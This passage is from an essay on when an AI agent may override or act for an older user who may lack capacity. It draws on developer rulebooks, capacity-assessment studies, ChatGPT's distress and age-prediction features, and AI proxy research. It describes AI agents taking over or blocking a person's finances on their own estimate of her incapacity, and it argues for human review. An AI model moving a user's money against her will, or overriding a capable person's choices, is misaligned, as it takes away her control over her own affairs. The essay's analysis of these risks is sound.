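The one-week delay protects her against a caller who persuades her to cancel the rules before she pays him. It also binds her when she is capable and has changed her mind, so she shouldn't make it much longer. The instruction to stop needs no delay, because if she stops the agent by mistake, her daughter can still pay the bills once Thomas has signed, whereas the loss could be permanent if the agent ignored a genuine order to stop.

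Any advance trigger has a weakness: she has to foresee what will go wrong. A fraudster who learns about the $1,000 limit can ask for $900 five times. She could add a limit on the weekly total, but she can't think of everything, and many people will never write any instructions.

Filling the gaps with a general clause that lets the agent take over "if you are confident that I no longer understand my finances" would bring back every problem of relying on the agent's own estimate, even though she had signed the clause. She could reasonably consent to be overruled by a daughter she has known for fifty years, but she has much less basis for judging how an AI agent will interpret her behaviour ten years and several software updates later. The clause would be safer if the agent's confidence triggered only a human assessment.

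### What developers' written rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". In the document's example, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may say so, but should then try to fix it as the programmer wishes.

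Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. The constitution describes users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which works as a presumption of capacity. However, its passages on autonomy and wellbeing don't include a test for when that presumption ends. A programmer's bug is also an easy case, because a bad fix rarely causes anyone to lose their home.

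The constitution's position on oversight is much like Carey's. When appropriately authorised people act as a check on AI, for example by telling Claude to stop an action, Claude should not undermine them, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Askell and colleagues reason that training may have left a model with mistaken views or harmful values that it can't see. They distinguish accepting oversight from blind obedience, and from doing whatever an individual user says. So Claude may decline to send the widow's $9,000, which is very different from moving her money against her will.

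"Principal" has a wider meaning there than in the law of agency. It covers both users and operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. If a care-home company supplied the widow's agent, the company's instructions would carry weight too, and it might have its own views about how she should spend her savings.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but accept that clear rules make more sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to taking over an old woman's finances, so by their own reasoning that decision seems to call for a fixed rule.

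OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values around which OpenAI organises the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the revision also adds a principle that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct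 or stop it.

Human agency favours the early steps, since a good question or a plain explanation helps the widow choose for herself. Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply. She intends to protect her savings, which is why she wants to send them to a man who claims to be from her bank. An agent that declines is arguably more faithful to her intent than one that pays. But the same reasoning could let an agent replace almost any instruction with what it thinks she meant. The Spec now also tells models to use memories and past conversations as evidence of what a person wants. That would help an agent notice that a payment is out of character, but it could also lead the agent to hold her to preferences she has given up.

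Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that several considerations already settle many of its new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A widow with mild dementia who gives a clear but alarming instruction is a difficult case. Written rules also state only what a company wants. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

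## Evidence on AI systems that judge or act for impaired people

The widow could tell her AI agent to alert Thomas to any signs of a problem with her mental state, but this would help her only if its assessments were usually right. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recognise incapacity and mental illness. OpenAI already acts on estimates of this kind.

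### Judging capacity from a case file

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) studied 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital for assessment. A forensic medicine specialist, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had examined each person and recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code. The researchers wrote an anonymous summary of each file, leaving out the recommendation, and gave the summaries and the text of the law to three models. The table shows how often each model chose the same outcome as the specialists.

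| Specialists' recommendation | People | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of a mental disorder | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, for old age, disability or serious illness | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| A legal adviser for major transactions | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
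| All cases, including one of overspending or addiction | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

A model that answered "full guardianship" every time would have scored 65.8%, so the overall scores are less impressive than they look. All three models matched the specialists on 94 to 96% of the people who needed either full guardianship or none. For the 45 people in the two middle groups, Gemini matched the specialists 49% of the time, ChatGPT 24% and Claude 20%.

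When the models missed a case of guardianship at the person's own request, they usually recommended full guardianship instead, which is a wrongful override. This was partly because the summaries omitted whether the person had asked for guardianship, which is a legal requirement for that form. Newer models may handle borderline cases better, but with the same summaries they would still lack this information.

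Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. The study could not easily detect this, because the specialists recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia. A model could match most of those recommendations by taking the status approach to capacity and judging from the diagnosis alone.

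The widow's agent would also have only her messages and bank records, whereas the summaries included what specialists had found by examining the person, such as difficulty following the interview. The Turkish categories mostly concern a person's affairs in general, so the study does not show whether a model can tell if someone understands a particular house sale.

The models explained their answers well even when the answers were wrong. Forensic specialists rated 84% of the explanations as adequate. A safety check for poorly justified guardianship, or for ignoring milder options, flagged only four of the 702 answers, although 121 differed from the specialists' recommendation. So if the agent sends Thomas a persuasive paragraph about his sister's decline, he should not treat its fluency as evidence that it is correct.

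Two specialists also reviewed 60 cases, always first without a model's answer and then with it. They revised their first opinion in 13.3% of cases without the answer and in 6.7% with it. Aydogan and colleagues interpret the lower rate as a tentative sign of more consistent decisions. It could equally mean that the specialists questioned themselves less, or that they remembered the cases from the first review.

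### Judging symptoms from conversation

Models have also done fairly well at recognising psychiatric symptoms in what people say. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated each patient on 100 items. A comparison group of 108 early-career clinicians rated video recordings of the interviews, and an expert panel supplied the reference answers. The two best models got 72% of the items right, which put them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. On the interview with a manic patient, GPT-5.1 scored 76% and the average clinician 68%.

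When they erred, clinicians tended to find symptoms that the experts did not, whereas the models more often answered that they could not tell, sometimes when the transcript should have been enough to decide. An agent that answers that it cannot tell is less likely to override a capable person. But the test was very small, with only three simulated interviews.

*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) found that a model rated symptom severity in people at risk of schizophrenia about as reliably as human raters did. The model usually did better with interviews that systematically asked about symptoms than with open conversation, and it tended to underestimate symptoms the person had not mentioned.

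The widow doesn't describe her memory when she asks her agent to pay the gas bill, so an agent that only follows her everyday requests may learn little about it. The agent could ask questions to test her understanding, but it would then be assessing her, and she should know what the questions are for.

### What ChatGPT does when it detects distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users at the time, this came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

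Suppose a detector caught 99% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Out of every million users, it would flag 693 correctly and 9,993 wrongly, so only about 6.5% of its alerts would be right.

OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough dangerous conversations. This is reasonable when the main result of an alarm is a more careful reply. ChatGPT may switch to a safer model, give a crisis line number or suggest that the user talk to someone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, explains that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a friend or a professional. A healthy person who got such a reply by mistake might feel patronised but would not lose control over anything.

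The replies are not always good. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. In an outside study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to messages containing psychotic symptoms and to comparison messages. All three versions tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages, according to JAMA Network, though GPT-5 did better than the free product. Experts do not fully agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time.

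Since May 2026, ChatGPT can also alert another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. It then works as follows:

1. Automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
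3. Trained staff review the situation, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but no transcript.

This is much like the widow's instruction to tell Thomas, but with a useful safeguard, because a person reviews what the system flags before anyone else is told. OpenAI warns that a notice may still not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

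The feature covers only self-harm, so a man giving away his savings during a manic episode would not trigger it. He could also remove his contact at any time. That protects a capable user who has changed his mind, but it also lets someone who is becoming ill remove his sister as his contact when he needs her. The widow's draft instructions address this by delaying changes for a week.

### Restricting adults on an estimate of their age

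ChatGPT's age prediction goes further than an alert because it uses an estimate to restrict what a person can do. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began in January 2026 to estimate which accounts probably belong to someone under 18 and to apply its protections for teenagers to them. These protections reduce exposure to sensitive content.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were soon put in the teenage version. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) said that YouTube's system had also wrongly flagged "countless" accounts belonging to adults.

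An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a minor can correct this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official identity document or a selfie video. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Where the option is available, users can verify their age in advance, and OpenAI will then not run age prediction on their accounts.

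This procedure requires an adult to prove that the estimate is wrong. That is fairly easy for age, because a passport settles the question, but the widow has no document that proves she understands a house sale. If her agent restricted her account because it thought she was incapable, she might wait weeks for an assessment, and two doctors might then disagree about her. A system for capacity would therefore need to presume, as the law does, that a person is capable until shown otherwise.

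### Where older people draw the line

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked older Americans how far an AI agent should go. They interviewed 16 people who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. Most had low incomes. In sessions of about an hour, a researcher read out illustrated stories and asked what the participants thought of the agent's behaviour. In one story, an agent tells a woman's son about driving mistakes she has not mentioned. In another, a man who tends to wander tries to leave the house, and the agent locks the front door and alerts his wife.

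The healthy participants mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did as it was told. One 71-year-old man said the agent "can only do what you tell 'em". A 74-year-old woman did not want help with her money because she checked her bank account almost every day. Many believed that they would notice their own decline or that their families would step in. But one described a 92-year-old mother-in-law who had knocked about four side mirrors off her car and kept driving, apparently without her children saying anything, until a mechanic refused to pass the car at inspection.

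Participants with memory problems were more willing to let an agent intervene. A 69-year-old man thought that if he often made mistakes like those in a story about overspending, "my children need to know". Several wanted an agent that knew them well to speak for them when they no longer could, and a 70-year-old woman wanted to write it into her legal documents while she still had her faculties. But they did not want it to report everything. One woman worried that it would "rat you out" to her children about her driving.

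The relatives who cared for them generally wanted to control the agent themselves. An agent that promised to be the widow's advocate but took orders from her daughter would have to break its promise or disobey the daughter when the two disagreed.

The study cannot establish that people want an agent to take more control as their abilities decline. The healthy participants heard stories about healthy people, and the others heard stories about people with memory problems, so the two groups were judging different situations. The groups also overlapped, since seven of the 16 participants in the healthy group said in a questionnaire that they had memory problems. Nobody used a real agent. The participants with memory problems were all still well enough to consent to the study, so their answers are hopes about a later stage of decline.

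Participants in the study also expected an agent to know their habits and wishes by the time they needed it, which would take years. But many healthy people did not want one yet, and some feared that accepting it would make dementia more likely. Chang and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in the background and starts helping only when its user is ready.

That arrangement resembles a springing power, but without the privacy, because the agent would have been reading its user's bank statements all along.

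### Training an AI proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues ran four workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained ACPAgent, a prototype AI proxy for advance care planning. In advance care planning, people record the treatment they would want if they lost capacity. The participants told ACPAgent which activities and goals mattered most to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

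They worked through five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, an attempt to restart the heart). They then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round. ACPAgent ran on the model GPT-4o, and its "training" meant adding each person's latest answers to its instructions.

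ACPAgent's recommendation matched the participant's first choice in 56 of 75 cases (74.7%). In nine more cases, participants had first chosen the opposite but agreed with the recommendation after reading ACPAgent's reasoning, bringing total agreement to 65 cases (86.7%).

The training contributed little even to that figure. The outlook was better in the first two scenarios than in the other three, which involved advanced decline. A rule that recommended CPR in only the first two, regardless of what the participants had said about themselves, would have matched 53 of their 75 choices.

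The nine changes of mind may have been good decisions. One woman said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, and an explanation that helps a capable person reconsider is useful. However, because of these changes, the 86.7% partly measures how persuasive ACPAgent was. One man complained that it was "very agreeable" and should have challenged him more.

Agreement by capable people is even weaker evidence of how the proxy would perform once they had lost capacity. In the workshops, participants rejected ten recommendations, for example because ACPAgent had overlooked their family's feelings or the cost of care. A proxy acting for an unconscious patient would have carried out all ten. Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference during a single session, and a proxy might have to rely on answers that were ten years old.

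Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, favour building AI systems that predict what an incapacitated patient would have chosen, but they accept that it is hard, if not impossible, to check afterwards whether a prediction was right. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and she can no longer reliably say what she used to want. She may die as a result of the decision. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

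Earp and colleagues reply that these difficulties apply just as much to relatives, and that the fair course is to compare AI systems with them. They cite an early prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates of human proxies' accuracy. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes about a third of the time. One man in their workshops had panicked in his mother's last hours and given the doctor the wrong instructions, although she had told him she wanted a quiet death.

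An AI proxy may be worth consulting even if it is often wrong. Participants disagreed about whether it should do more than advise. One woman said she would trust it over a doctor, or over relatives who wanted to keep her alive no matter what. A man who had agreed with four of its five recommendations still thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a bot. Sim and colleagues favour a middle role, in which the agent explains the patient's recorded wishes to her family and doctors and records its reasons, usually with human oversight.

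### Appointing an AI system as a health-care agent

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers letting a patient appoint a chatbot to make her medical decisions once she loses capacity. This "roboagent" could be a personal AI companion or a chatbot with no training on her values and preferences. The essay raises concerns about autonomy, bias, consent, and the effects on families' trust and doctors' well-being. It calls for clearer law and ethical guidance on the status of such agents.

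The 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act allows only individuals to serve as agents, which rules out AI systems. If a legislature removed that limit, the Act's rule that agents may not make the finding of incapacity themselves would be well worth keeping for AI systems.

None of these studies tests an AI agent that judges a person incapable and then acts for her. The models in the Turkish study gave opinions about people but had no power over them. ACPAgent made recommendations for patients who were already assumed to lack capacity, and the agents that Chang and colleagues described existed only in stories.

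Separate tests of judging capacity and acting for a person cannot show how well an agent would do both, because the same gap in its knowledge could cause mistakes in each. For example, an agent that did not know the widow was grateful to the neighbour might take her low price as a sign of incapacity and then block the sale as contrary to her interests. Its mistaken view that the sale was against her interests would also seem to confirm that she lacked capacity.

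Researchers could test such an agent without letting it take over anything. The agent could record when it would have stopped deferring to the person and what it would have done next, while clinicians who had not seen its records assessed the same people. Patients recovering from delirium would be especially informative because they could say within weeks which of the agent's decisions they would have wanted. Earp and colleagues' warning that illness can change a person's answers would apply to these patients too.
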